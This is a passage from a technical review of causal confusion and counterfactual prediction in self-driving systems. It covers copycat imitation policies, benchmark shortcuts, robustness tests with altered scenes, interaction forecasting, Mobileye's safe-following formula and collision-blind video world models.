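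Researchers call this the copycat problem. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that others had called it "inertia" or "causal confusion". It adds that a network can learn to copy the previous action even when that action isn't an input, because it can recover the action from a sequence of images.

According to *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022), a copycat policy that meets a pedestrian usually brakes late or not at all. In the earlier example of the pedestrian 24 m ahead, a driver going 15 m/s on a dry road who starts braking after 0.5 s stops in 21.6 m. A policy that starts braking 0.2 s later needs 24.6 m and hits him.

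Wen and colleagues tested whether policies trained by imitation in six simulated robot tasks were copying previous actions. They trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it, and its errors were lower for the imitators than for the experts in all six tasks, by a factor of nearly 40 in the humanoid task. Some of the simulated cheetahs never started to run. To reduce the copying, they trained a second network to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features, and adjusted those features to make the prediction fail. The second network also received the correct next action, so training removed only the information about the past that the policy didn't need for its next move. This improved performance on the robot tasks, but it is weak evidence about cars.

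### Planning without cameras

A related problem was that a policy could score well on a common test without seeing the road. Many researchers ran open-loop tests on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, and measured how far a three-second plan lay from the human driver's path. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave a small network no images, only the car's velocity, acceleration, yaw angle and a navigation command. Its plans were on average 0.35 m from the human path. Two well-known camera-based planners, UniAD and VAD, averaged 0.46 m and 0.37 m with the same information about the car's motion. The car drives straight ahead in nearly three quarters of the data, so its current motion is a good guide to its path over the next three seconds.

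Li and colleagues then altered VAD's inputs. Blank images raised its average error only from 0.37 to 0.46 m, whereas halving the speed it received raised the error to 3.19 m. The sensitivity to speed is reasonable in itself, since a car at half the speed would be somewhere else after three seconds. The small effect of the images is more worrying, although blanking them did raise the collision rate of the plans from 0.33% to 0.54%. The small network's plans also crossed the edge of the road nearly twice as often as UniAD's, a weakness that the usual scores missed.

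Newer tests reward this shortcut less. NAVSIM leaves out scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction, and scores four-second plans on measures that include avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) reports that a network given only the car's motion and the driving command scores 66.4 out of 100 on NAVSIM's first version, compared with 93.7 for the camera-based planner DrivoR and 94.8 for human drivers.

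They then found another shortcut. They replaced DrivoR's view of the current scene with stored features from earlier drives through the same place and retrained the planner on these. The modified planner had information about the road but none about the cars or pedestrians currently on it, yet it still scored 91.1 on NAVSIM. It drove more cautiously, particularly where traffic is usually dense. In most cases where it correctly stopped at a red light, the car's initial motion already showed that the human driver was braking. The result shows that NAVSIM requires little reaction to traffic. It does not show that the original DrivoR ignores traffic. The same substitution lowered performance far more on Bench2Drive, where the policy has to drive whole routes in a simulator.

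### Withholding the shortcuts in training

py123d_garage, an open training recipe from November 2026, targets the copycat problem. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a policy with 68 million parameters that learned from about 1,800 hours of public driving data in under a day on a single eight-GPU machine. Its inputs are the current front-camera image, one from a second earlier, the car's speed and, optionally, three target points on the route ahead. Including the speed makes copying more likely. The policy can also learn another shortcut from the target points, steering towards a point even when it lies off the road.

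The recipe therefore introduces speed and target points late. In the first stage, the network learns only to perceive the scene. In the second, it learns to plan using the speed. The third stage adds target points but drops each of the three with 91% probability, so about three quarters of the examples contain none (0.91³ ≈ 0.75). The policy keeps the older camera image because a single image contains no information about motion, even though a pair of images could reveal the car's last action.

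In AlpaSim, a photorealistic closed-loop simulator, this policy beat Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, NVIDIA's larger models that reason in words. Alpamayo 1 had trained on 80,000 hours of driving. Plain imitation can evidently perform well if the training is careful, but the models differ in too many ways for us to attribute the win to the copycat remedy alone. KE:SAI also found that, with equal computing time, adding the target points late works better than supplying them from the start, which is more direct evidence for that part of the training method.

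Copying also goes wrong when the expert can see more than the learner. In simulators, the expert is often a program with access to the exact position of every object, so it may brake for a child hidden behind a van while the learner's cameras show only the van. The child is then a hidden confounder. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) similarly treats the hazard that makes a driver brake and so switches on the dashboard light. The learner may learn to brake for vans or learn nothing useful. Andreas Geiger made this point in a September 2026 lecture, summarised in KE:SAI's *Talks*. Restricting the expert to what the learner can perceive and providing denser target points sharply reduced infractions without changing the network's architecture.

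### Roadworks without cones

To find out what a policy has learned to react to, researchers can change one thing in a scene and let it drive. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, built 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something that the standard CARLA scenarios never include, such as an unfamiliar obstacle or an animal crossing the road. They tested seven learned policies:

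| Policy | Main input | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | front camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | front camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | cameras and laser scanner | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
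| PlanT 2.0 | exact object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |

The average relative drop was 22.8%. Orion's small drop is less impressive because it failed on almost half of the familiar routes.

The roadworks provide the clearest evidence of causal confusion. PlanT 2.0 receives the true position of every object from the simulator, so faulty perception can't explain its mistakes. It scored 100 at standard construction sites, but 0 when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones and left the large warning sign in the road. (This score combines the success rate with a driving score.) On another route, they placed a mailbox on the centre line, where it blocked nobody, and PlanT made an extensive evasive manoeuvre, apparently because the mailbox stood where a cone would have been. The policy had learned to go around cones and similar objects, which in training always accompanied a blocked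 lane.

The largest drops came in scenes that called for unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. In these scenes, the combined score of the four best policies fell by 53.6% on average. All four scored zero when a wall stood across the road, in most cases printed with a life-size picture of a road. TransFuser++ failed too, although it has a laser scanner. It is harder to identify the cause of the drop in these pairs because the familiar route in each is an empty road, so the drop reflects the difficulty of the obstacle as well as its novelty. In training, the policies had seen only obstacles they could pass, so the problem may be mostly that they lacked an example, as with the man holding the whiskey bottle.

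The policies did much better when they only had to slow or stop for something that looked different, dropping 7.2% on average. The perception systems of TransFuser++ and HiP-AD mostly recognised deer and zebras as something to brake for, though they often missed pigs and crocodiles. Stickers and snow on stop signs affected only one of the four best policies. Most also drove normally past crowds on the pavement and construction sites in other lanes. So they seem to have learned something fairly general about braking for things ahead, but much less about going around them.

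Policies can also respond completely differently to the same obstacle. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) tested several of them in twelve runs each, in which the remaining gap was too narrow for the car. TransFuser++ and its successor TFv6 stopped every time, while SimLingo and BridgeDrive hit the obstacle every time. The version of BridgeDrive used in *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes its perception network from TFv6. If the same version was involved in the crashes, the problem was probably in its planning, not its perception.

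Pearl and Mackenzie predicted that programmers would have to add reactions to new situations themselves, and two further results partly support this prediction. Gerstenecker and colleagues extended a rule-based driving program to cover their new scenes, and it succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes, compared with 97.0% of the familiar ones. Huang and colleagues kept the learned policies unchanged and added a supervisory system with explicit driving skills, including one that plans a path around an obstacle from its measured size. This system raised BridgeDrive's success rate on the changed routes from 75% to 94%.

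By then, Huang and colleagues had revised their system using Fail2Drive itself, so the routes were no longer new to it. An earlier version, frozen before those revisions, had already raised SimLingo's success rate across familiar and changed routes from 67% to 80%. The same obstacle skill covers hay bales, walls and parked cars, so they don't each need a separately written reaction. AI coding agents helped to analyse the failures and revise the code.

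### Erasing one object at a time

Researchers can test a policy by painting one object out of its camera images and generating a new plan. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) did this with Alpamayo 1 on 210 street scenes from nuScenes in *What Do They See?*, calling the method Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis. They used an image generator to replace each of 3,062 objects in turn with plausible background. For each version of a scene, they averaged several sampled plans into one path, then measured the mean distance between the paths with and without the object.

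Erasing a bus moved the path by 0.66 m on average, a traffic light by 0.48 m, a person by 0.46 m and a car by 0.35 m. Among traffic lights whose colour could be determined, erasing red ones moved the path more than erasing green ones (0.76 m against 0.23 m), as one would hope. Other results were odd. Erasing a fire hydrant moved the path by 0.54 m on average across 17 hydrants, more than erasing a person did, and in one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket. Sometimes a pedestrian who had already crossed the road had more influence than one who was stepping in front of the car.

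Some of this may be noise. When Panda and colleagues ran the test with three random seeds, only 40% of the objects ranked among the three most influential in their scene stayed in the top three. Erasing an object brought the model's best plan closer to what the human driver had done in 49.3% of cases, which is about what random jitter would produce. They don't report how much the plan varies between runs on the same unedited image. The test was also unusual for the model, because it received a single still from the front camera and black images in place of the other cameras.

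Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, measured the noise first. They removed objects from more than 80,000 simulated scenes given to PlanT 2.0, which receives its surroundings as a list of objects. Merely changing the order of the list could alter the planned speed by up to 2 m/s or the path by up to 1.5 m, leaving aside the most extreme 1% of cases. They count an object as relevant only if removing it changes the plan by more than that:

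relevance = max(change in speed / 2 m/s, change in path / 1.5 m) > 1

None of the average shifts for Alpamayo 1 would pass this threshold, although the shifts for some individual objects would. Alpamayo 1's own noise level may be quite different.

A popular shortcut for explaining a policy's decisions is to read its attention weights, which control how much information flows from each object into the plan. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez used the removals to check this shortcut. It worked reasonably well on straight single-lane roads, but at intersections and on multi-lane roads the weights more often missed objects whose removal changed the plan or highlighted objects whose removal didn't.

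Removing an object is an intervention by the researcher, not by the policy. If the plan changes by more than the noise, the object's presence influenced it, but that doesn't show that the policy compared what would happen with and without braking. The toy policy that puts all its weight on the pedestrian would pass every removal test, since it brakes when he is there and doesn't when he isn't, yet it contains no information about what happens to a pedestrian if a car fails to brake. For models that also output a verbal explanation, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) adds a further check by erasing the object named as the reason.

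A plan that stays the same after an object is erased can be just as hard to interpret. If a pedestrian is on the crossing and the light is red, the car should stop for either, so erasing only one should not change the plan. Panda and colleagues suspect that their model often combines several cues in this way.

An edited image also differs from a counterfactual in Pearl's strict sense. Alpamayo 1 receives the car's recent motion along with the image. If the driver had begun to slow down for a pedestrian, removing the pedestrian from the image leaves the slowdown in the motion data, even though it wouldn't have happened without him. A model that keeps braking in the edited scene may be copying the last action or treating the slowdown as a sign of a hazard the camera can't see.

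## Predicting how other road users would react to the car

A driver changing lanes in dense traffic often has to start moving over before there is room and rely on the car behind to open a gap. A planner that expects the car behind not to react finds no gap and waits. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (*Interventional Behavior Prediction*, 2022) argue that such forecasts make a car drive too cautiously because they leave out the car's influence on other road users.

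A planner with several options therefore needs a separate forecast for each, such as what the car behind will do if the ego vehicle merges now and what it will do if the ego vehicle waits. Both are intervention questions. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) notes that waiting, creeping forward and accelerating at a left turn also lead to different views of the junction and leave different amounts of room to recover from a mistake.

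### Adding the plan to the input

A typical prediction network takes a map and everyone's recent movements, and outputs several possible paths for each road user. To make the forecast depend on the ego vehicle's plan, engineers add the planned path as another input. Training then works as it does for a world model, and the ego vehicle's recorded path serves as the plan. On the road, the planner compares the forecasts for several candidate paths.

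Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues called this task conditional behaviour prediction in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021). They developed the approach for situations such as lane changes, merges and unprotected turns, where a planner has to model how others will react. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) reports that benchmarks typically score forecasts that ignore the car's own plan, and *INTERACT* (2026) reports that most prediction models still ignore it.

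A network trained in this way can mistake correlation for causation. For example, a car setting off from a stop line suggests that the light has turned green, so the car in the next lane will probably set off too. But making the first car move would not cause the second to move.

### Courteous drivers

The same mistake can make a merge look safer than it is. Suppose that half of all drivers are courteous. Human drivers merge in front of a courteous driver 90% of the time and in front of anyone else 10% of the time. Courteous drivers always yield to a merging car, and the others yield 20% of the time. Over 1,000 encounters, this gives:

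| Driver behind | Encounters | Human drivers merge | Driver behind yields to them | Would yield if a car merged every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous | 500 | 450 | 450 | 500 |
| Not courteous | 500 | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 460 | 600 |

In the recordings, the driver behind yields in 460 of 500 merges. If the ego vehicle merged regardless of who was behind, he would yield in 600 of 1,000. In symbols:

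P(yield | merge) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92

P(yield | do(merge)) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60

The weights 0.9 and 0.1 are the shares of courteous and other drivers among those whom people chose to merge in front of, while 0.5 and 0.5 are their shares among all drivers. Courtesy is a confounder here, like the slippery road in the pedestrian example. A network that can't detect courtesy will learn the 92% figure, which will also match new recordings because the people in them also choose whom to merge in front of. If a planner relied on that figure and merged every time, 40 drivers in 100 would not yield, rather than the predicted 8.

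If the network can detect which drivers are courteous, it learns that courteous drivers yield 100% of the time and others 20%. These rates are the same whether a human chose to merge or a planner imposed the merge, so the gap closes. The planner can then merge in front of the courteous drivers and let the others pass.

The network doesn't need to know anyone's character. Human drivers can't see it either, so they go by signs such as a widening gap or a wave. If the network's input includes every sign that influenced the human drivers' choices, the conditional and interventional probabilities agree, even if the signs are unreliable. Recorded tracks show a widening gap but usually not a wave.

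*Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) describes a driving policy that tries to infer other drivers' internal states. The policy also receives a score for how much the ego vehicle influences each driver, computed as the difference between a forecast with the ego vehicle present and one without it. The data cannot directly confirm the forecast without the ego vehicle, because the ego vehicle is present in every scene.

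### Knowing the plan in advance

Tang and colleagues identified an error that would remain even if the network had complete information about the other drivers at the start. A human driver adjusts a merge while making it. The driver edges over, sees the car behind slow down, and completes the merge. If that car had not slowed, the driver might have pulled back, and the recording would contain a different path. A completed merge is therefore evidence that the driver behind made room, and a network that receives the whole path can use that evidence in its predictions.

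To put this in symbols, let hₜ be the human driver's position at step t and rₜ the ego vehicle's. In the recordings, both respond to what has happened so far, so the probability of a whole encounter is a product over all the steps:

P(h, r) = ∏ P(hₜ | past) × P(rₜ | past)

Conditioning on the path r keeps both kinds of factor, so it gives more weight to encounters in which the other driver behaved in a way that would have led a human to drive that path. The intervention do(r) removes the factors P(rₜ | past), because the ego vehicle follows its plan whatever happens. This leaves the product of the factors P(hₜ | past), in which the other driver reacts only to what the ego vehicle has already done.

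Some earlier work deliberately made the opposite assumption. *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) models how the other driver would think "if he had known the autonomous vehicle's future plan".

Tang and colleagues show the danger in a small simulation. A human-driven car travelling at 8 m/s and a robot car travelling at 5 m/s are each 15 m from the point where their paths cross. Because the robot car is slower, it would normally yield, but its plan is to accelerate hard to 10 m/s. In the conditional forecast, the human always yields and the cars never collide. When the robot car carries out the plan, some simulated humans keep going, those who do yield start braking much later than forecast, and some runs end in a collision.

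They then looked for the same error in Trajectron++, a prediction network, using real recordings from nuScenes. They divided the ego vehicle's six-second path into three segments and measured how much each one helped to predict other road users' movements in the first two seconds. Only the first segment should help, because nobody can react to something that hasn't happened yet. It reduced the average error by 1.5 cm, but the second and third segments reduced it by a further 0.5 and 0.4 cm. When they blocked the channel that gave the network a summary of the whole path, the two later segments no longer reduced the error at all.

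These are averages over all scenes, most of which involve little interaction, so they don't show how large the error would be in a contested merge. With the ego vehicle's path as an input, both versions of Trajectron++ had an average displacement error of 1.61 m for the best of six guesses, compared with 1.73 m without it. On a measure of how much probability the network assigns to what happened, the faulty version improved by 13.4% and the corrected one by 4.8%. Anyone choosing by that measure would pick the faulty version, because the test recordings also come from drivers who were reacting to one another.

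Newer designs can avoid this leak by simulating traffic one short step at a time. At each step, the planner sets the ego vehicle's next move and the network predicts everyone else's. *INTERACT* uses the step-by-step structure of an existing traffic model, SMART, to make its forecasts depend on the plan without retraining. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) also lets the plan change during the simulation, so the ego vehicle can abort a merge if the other car doesn't slow down. Neither method gives the network information about which drivers are courteous.

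### Deleting the cars that don't matter

A forecast of reactions is also unreliable if the network responds to the wrong road users. In 2021, networks seemed to hardly respond to other road users at all. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) found that existing predictors made no real use of interactions when trained on popular datasets. The same kinds of network did use them on SportVU, a dataset of sports players, where interactions matter more, so the networks' design was not the whole explanation.

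A year later, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, tested three prediction networks by deleting road users who should not have mattered. The researchers, from Google Research and Waymo, had people watch 20-second recordings from Waymo's public dataset and mark every car, cyclist and pedestrian that influenced the recording vehicle's driving. Five people labelled each scene, and a road user counted as relevant if any of them marked it. Even by this generous standard, only 13% were relevant. The researchers then deleted all the others and had the networks predict the recording vehicle's path again. Since no labeller thought the deleted road users had influenced the vehicle, the predictions should have stayed the same.

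For each scene, the researchers measured how much the error of the best of six predicted paths rose or fell. The average change was between 0.07 and 0.23 m, depending on the network, or 25–38% of the original error. Most scenes changed little, but in a few the error changed by more than a metre, sometimes by as much as 8 m. Most of this was not visible in the overall accuracy scores. For the MultiPath++ network, the average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 m, because better predictions in 43% of scenes largely offset the worse ones elsewhere.

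The networks were still more sensitive to relevant road users than to irrelevant ones. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted equal numbers of each, the error changed by an average of 0.15 m for the relevant ones and 0.05 m for the irrelevant ones. Some of the sensitivity probably arises because the edited scenes are unusually empty. The networks also sometimes seem to have used other vehicles to work out where the road was, although they had a map. After the deletions, some of the predicted paths broke the rules of the road. Training on more data helped, and so did randomly removing stationary road users during training, which reduced the average change for one version of MultiPath++ from 0.23 to 0.18 m and made it more accurate overall.

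In *Super Agents and Confounders*, a follow-up on newer networks, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) measured how much each neighbour contributed to a forecast's accuracy. A few neighbours improved it, but more made it worse. On scenes that the network had not trained on, the two effects nearly cancelled out, so it did only slightly better than if it had ignored all the neighbours. Which neighbours helped also varied considerably between training runs of the same design, which is hard to explain if the networks had learned who influences whom.

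The existence of harmful neighbours is only weak evidence against the networks. Jost and colleagues identified these neighbours knowing the true path, and in hindsight even a good forecaster will have drawn a wrong conclusion from some relevant information. The near-cancellation is more worrying. Their remedy limits how much information about the neighbours can reach the forecast beyond what the predicted vehicle's own motion already provides. It made the networks more robust to deleted road users and noisy inputs, and in many cases more accurate.

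Deletion tests also don't show whether a model can predict how the ego vehicle will affect other road users, which planning requires. Roelofs and colleagues tested the opposite direction of influence, measuring how other road users affect the forecast for the recording vehicle.

### Thirteen futures from one moment

Directly checking a forecast of reactions requires seeing what happens when the car does different things in the same situation. A real log contains only one action and one outcome, and Howard and Kunze (2023) point out in *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour* that a car can't experiment on a public road. They used simulation to work out whose decisions influenced whom in 3,396 real scenes, each with one car following another and a third driving independently. This identified the links significantly better than methods that search the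 recorded movements for patterns. But the simulation relies on an assumption about how drivers choose and pursue a target speed, and the accuracy of its results depends on that assumption.

In *BranchDrive*, Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon (2026) run the experiment entirely in the CARLA simulator. An expert program with access to the simulator's internal data drives a route, and the researchers pick a moment just before it makes a safety-relevant manoeuvre. They then rerun the route with the same settings and random seed, but replace the expert's actions for 2.5 s from that moment. In each rerun, the car accelerates straight ahead, brakes, steers left or steers right, at one of three strengths, and then the expert takes over again. The twelve reruns and the original drive give thirteen futures for each moment.

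Strict checks left 606 of 2,467 moments, with 7,878 futures. The reruns start from the beginning of the route, not from a saved state, so the surrounding traffic may differ slightly by the time the actions diverge. Khanzada and colleagues discarded moments where these differences were too large, and they do not claim the remaining futures are exact counterfactuals.

They trained several networks to predict the car's path over the 2.5 s and tested them on 87 moments that they had held back:

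| Input | Average displacement error |
|---|---|
| None (average of the training data) | 5.82 m |
| Action only | 4.90 m |
| Recent motion, route and controls | 4.24 m |
| Action and six cameras | 3.55 m |
| Action and a true overhead view of the scene | 3.11 m |
| Action, recent motion, route, controls and cameras | 2.53 m |
| Action, recent motion, route and controls | 2.20 m |

The best network clearly used the proposed action, because giving it the wrong one raised its error by about 3 m. But the test mainly measures how well the network predicts the ego vehicle's own motion, which depends much more on the vehicle's speed and controls than on how other road users react. That may be why adding cameras didn't help.

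The networks also predicted six other quantities, but only the smallest distance to a relevant road user and the shortest time to collision involve other road users. No network predicted the time to collision well. Across the six quantities, the network that best predicted the path underestimated how much the choice of action matters. The differences it predicted between actions were typically about 65% as large as the real ones.

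The network's forecasts were still good enough to improve decisions on average. Khanzada and colleagues scored each future by giving equal weight to distance from others, progress and comfort. The expert's actions scored 0.536, the actions the network ranked highest scored 0.570, and the best of the thirteen scored 0.611. However, the network's choices brought the car 3.3 cm closer to other road users on average, so they failed a safety check the researchers had set in advance. The researchers then subtracted a safety margin of 7.5 m from the predicted distances, which was large enough to cover the network's overestimates in about 95% of moments. With this margin, the system rejected every alternative to the expert's action.

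### Simulated traffic that reacts

The other vehicles in CARLA react according to rules that programmers wrote. Video world models could learn reactions from real traffic instead, and *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) documents many developers' claims that their models can make counterfactual predictions. According to *CausalDrive* (2026), some of these models need everyone's future path as an input, so the traffic can't respond to the ego vehicle, while others take only the ego vehicle's action but often ignore it.

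*BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. Its model, from Nvidia and KAIST, generates two videos together from a single camera image: a realistic view from the car and a simple overhead diagram with vehicles as coloured boxes. In the camera view, vehicles often hide one another, and the same movement across the image can correspond to very different speeds. In the diagram, a given number of pixels always represents the same distance, so the model can more easily learn how vehicles move relative to the road and to each other.

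The diagram also helps the model follow a planned path. The model generates the video in short chunks, and before each one, the program shifts and rotates the latest diagram to show how the scene would look if only the ego vehicle moved. The network uses this as a guide and predicts what the other vehicles do. When the researchers supplied the recorded path as the plan, the path in the generated video was on average 3.8 m from the recorded one in one dataset and 3.4 m in another. For a baseline that generates only the camera view, the averages were 5.9 and 5.4 m.

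Seo and colleagues then gave the model paths that the real car had not taken. In their examples, a following vehicle slows down after the car cuts in, and a crossing vehicle stops when the car proceeds. They also showed 25 people pairs of videos, one from BirdDreams and one from a baseline, made from the same starting image, road layout and path for the car. Participants judged the surrounding traffic more realistic in the BirdDreams video in 57% of 375 comparisons, more realistic in the baseline's video in 24%, and equally realistic in 19%.

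Most of the advantage seems to come from more believable motion. When participants preferred one video, they marked what was wrong with the other:

| Problem | BirdDreams | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible motion, such as vehicles vanishing | 9% | 27% |
| Unnatural driving | 6% | 24% |
| No appropriate reaction | 11% | 19% |

The percentages refer to all 375 comparisons. BirdDreams lost only 24% of them, so participants complained of a missing reaction in almost half of its losses, compared with a third of the baseline's.

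A reaction can also be realistic without being likely. From the same image and ego path, BirdDreams can generate one video with a collision and another without, depending on the random seed. This variation is appropriate because real drivers don't all react alike, but a planner needs the probability of each outcome. In the merging example, a model in which 92% of drivers yield and one in which 60% do could both produce convincing videos every time, and people comparing single videos could not tell which model was right. BirdDreams generates its video in sequence, so it should largely avoid the error that Tang and colleagues found in Trajectron++. But its design does not remove the confounding by courtesy, because it learned from recordings of drivers who chose when to merge.

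### Merges that nobody attempts

Even a network that can detect which drivers are courteous needs examples of people merging in front of both kinds. In the merging example, people merge in front of 50 uncourteous drivers per 1,000 encounters, which is enough to learn that 20% of those drivers yield. If people never merged in front of uncourteous drivers, the recordings would contain no evidence of how those drivers respond, and the network's estimate would be a guess based on other situations.

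Planning makes such guesses more dangerous. A planner searches for the path with the best predicted outcome, so it tends to pick paths whose forecasts are too optimistic. Tang and colleagues recommend adding a detector for plans unlike those in the training data, so that the planner doesn't rely on forecasts for them. This limits the damage but also rules out some manoeuvres that would have been fine.

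Generated data can only partly fill the gap. *RISE* (2026) takes real scenes from two driving datasets and uses a video generator to continue them with incidents that did not happen. This gives a driving model dangerous situations to train on, but the reactions in the clips come from the generator, so they aren't evidence of what real drivers would do.

Recordings of the car's own merges would be better evidence. But to collect them, the car would have to try to merge in front of many drivers who don't yield, so it would need to begin each merge early and slowly enough to abandon it. The recordings would then cover only cautious merges, and drivers may respond differently to a car that moves over more decisively.

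## Choosing an action by comparing predicted futures

Engineers can program some "what if" questions into a self-driving car without using machine learning. One is whether the car would hit the vehicle in front if that vehicle suddenly braked hard. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) answer this with a formula in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The formula is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules from the company Mobileye that expresses the legal duty to take reasonable care mathematically.

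### The safe following distance

The formula assumes the worst behaviour within fixed limits. The front car, travelling at speed u, brakes at B, the hardest braking the rules expect of it. The ego vehicle, travelling at speed v, takes a response time ρ to react and may still be accelerating at a during that time. It then brakes at b, the gentlest braking the rules allow in an emergency. The smallest safe gap is

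d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms are the distance the ego vehicle covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response takes 0.5 s, the acceleration is 2 m/s², and the braking is 4 m/s² behind and 8 m/s² in front. Then

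d = 10 + 0.25 + 21²/8 − 20²/16 = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 m

which is about two seconds of driving. If the gap shrinks below this, the ego vehicle must brake at 4 m/s² or more once the response time is over, and keep braking until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, provided that the front car never brakes harder than 8 m/s² and never reverses. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of these rules, states similar guarantees as theorems, including one for cars that meet head-on.

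This is an intervention question about the worst case rather than about probabilities. It can be answered from the physics of braking, without recordings of traffic, but the answer depends on the chosen limits. If the ego vehicle could also count on braking at 8 m/s², a gap of 12.8 m would be enough. If it had to allow for a front car that stops instantly, it would need 65.4 m, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that traffic could not flow normally at such distances. They want regulators to set the limits.

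The formula can rule out following too closely, but it can't help a car choose between two paths that both meet its safety standard, or predict whether a pedestrian at the kerb is about to step out.

### Propose, predict, score and choose

A more general method compares predicted futures in four steps:

1. Propose a set of candidate paths. Some planners take them from a fixed library of several thousand, and others generate new ones for each scene.
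2. Predict what would follow if the car drove each path.
3. Score each predicted future for safety, progress and comfort.
4. Choose the path with the best score, drive the first part of it, and start again with fresh sensor readings.

Pearl's rule for rational choice has the same form, except that it weights each possible outcome of an action by its probability. The planners in this section mostly generate one future per path.

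Many planners skip the second step and train a network to score each path directly from the current sensor features, using examples of good and bad paths. DrivoR, which did well on NAVSIM even without a view of current traffic, works this way. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby and colleagues, 2026), which introduced DrivoR, points out that such a planner depends on its scorer to pick the best candidate reliably. A planner that predicts explicitly also depends on its scorer, but engineers can inspect the predicted future to see whether the forecast or the score was wrong.

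A world model's forecasts are hard to validate because recordings can test them only for the paths people drove, and the planner also needs forecasts for the paths people avoided. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the same weakness in simulators. A simulator may reproduce one driving policy's accident rate almost perfectly but still be wrong when a new policy makes an occasional strange move that confuses human drivers, because the old policy never made that move.

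### From one image to a predicted video

A video world model carries out the second step by generating the pictures the car's camera would record. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes a model that generates 25 frames from a single camera image and a planned path.

Each frame consists of about 490,000 numbers, so an encoder network first compresses it to about 10,000. In training, the program adds random noise to a compressed clip z from a recording. The world model then estimates z from the noisy clip, the clip's first image, and the path the car drove. If the estimate is ẑ, the loss is λ|ẑ − z|², where the weight λ depends on how much noise the program added. To make a prediction, the program gives the world model pure noise, the current image, and a candidate path, and the model removes the noise in 30 steps. A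 decoder then turns the result back into images.

The network learns to use the path because doing so lowers the loss. For example, when a recorded path bends left, the view swings left too. If a path leads into a parked truck, the network should predict that the truck will grow until it fills the picture, but it can learn this only from recordings where something similar happens.

The loss has no term for collisions. A distant pedestrian accounts for very few of the 10,000 numbers, so an error about him adds little to the loss compared with an error about the road or the sky. A single image also doesn't show how fast anyone is moving, so the model has to guess speed from cues such as posture and position in the lane.

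### Missing collisions

Ordinary driving datasets contain almost no collisions because the drivers who record them usually resolve a conflict before it becomes a crash. Even recordings of dangerous situations nearly always end safely. The Wisconsin researchers call this survivorship bias and argue that it makes world models too optimistic.

As with the merges nobody attempts, the recordings contain few examples of the risky choice. Many drivers continue past a pedestrian near the road, but mostly when they can see that it is safe, so the network can learn that continuing ends well whatever the pedestrian does.

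To test for this bias, the researchers took 100 dashcam recordings in which the filming car had a collision. They gave two published world models, Vista and GEM, one image from each recording and the path the car then drove, but no information about how anyone else would move. They started the predictions about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 s before impact. People who didn't know which model had made each video then judged whether it showed a collision.

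In videos starting 0.5 s before impact, Vista showed a collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%. Both rates were lower at the three earlier starting points. The early misses count less against the models, because many situations that look dangerous two seconds ahead end safely, and a good forecaster wouldn't predict a crash in all of them. By half a second before impact, the outcome is usually clear.

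The collisions were missing from the videos in several ways. Often the ego vehicle left the path it was supposed to follow, for instance by stopping. In other videos, the two vehicles moved at the same speed so that the gap never closed, or the scene froze. Together, these failures accounted for nearly two thirds of the scenes for both models. In the remaining videos without a collision, the other road user changed course or vanished. One recording showed a van crossing in front of the ego vehicle. In Vista's version the van disappeared, and in GEM's the ego vehicle stopped, although the path it was supposed to follow led into the van.

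A planner can't use such a forecast to reject a dangerous path, because if the video for "keep going" shows a car that stops, the planner is scoring the wrong action. *AD-R1* (2026) also reports an "optimistic bias" in world models and offers a benchmark of 450 scenes with unsafe paths to measure this bias.

### Retraining on accident videos

The Wisconsin researchers trained their own model on both routine driving from nuScenes and dashcam videos of accidents. About 41% of the training examples contained a crash. The researchers also changed the loss to give more weight to errors in the parts of the image showing other road users.

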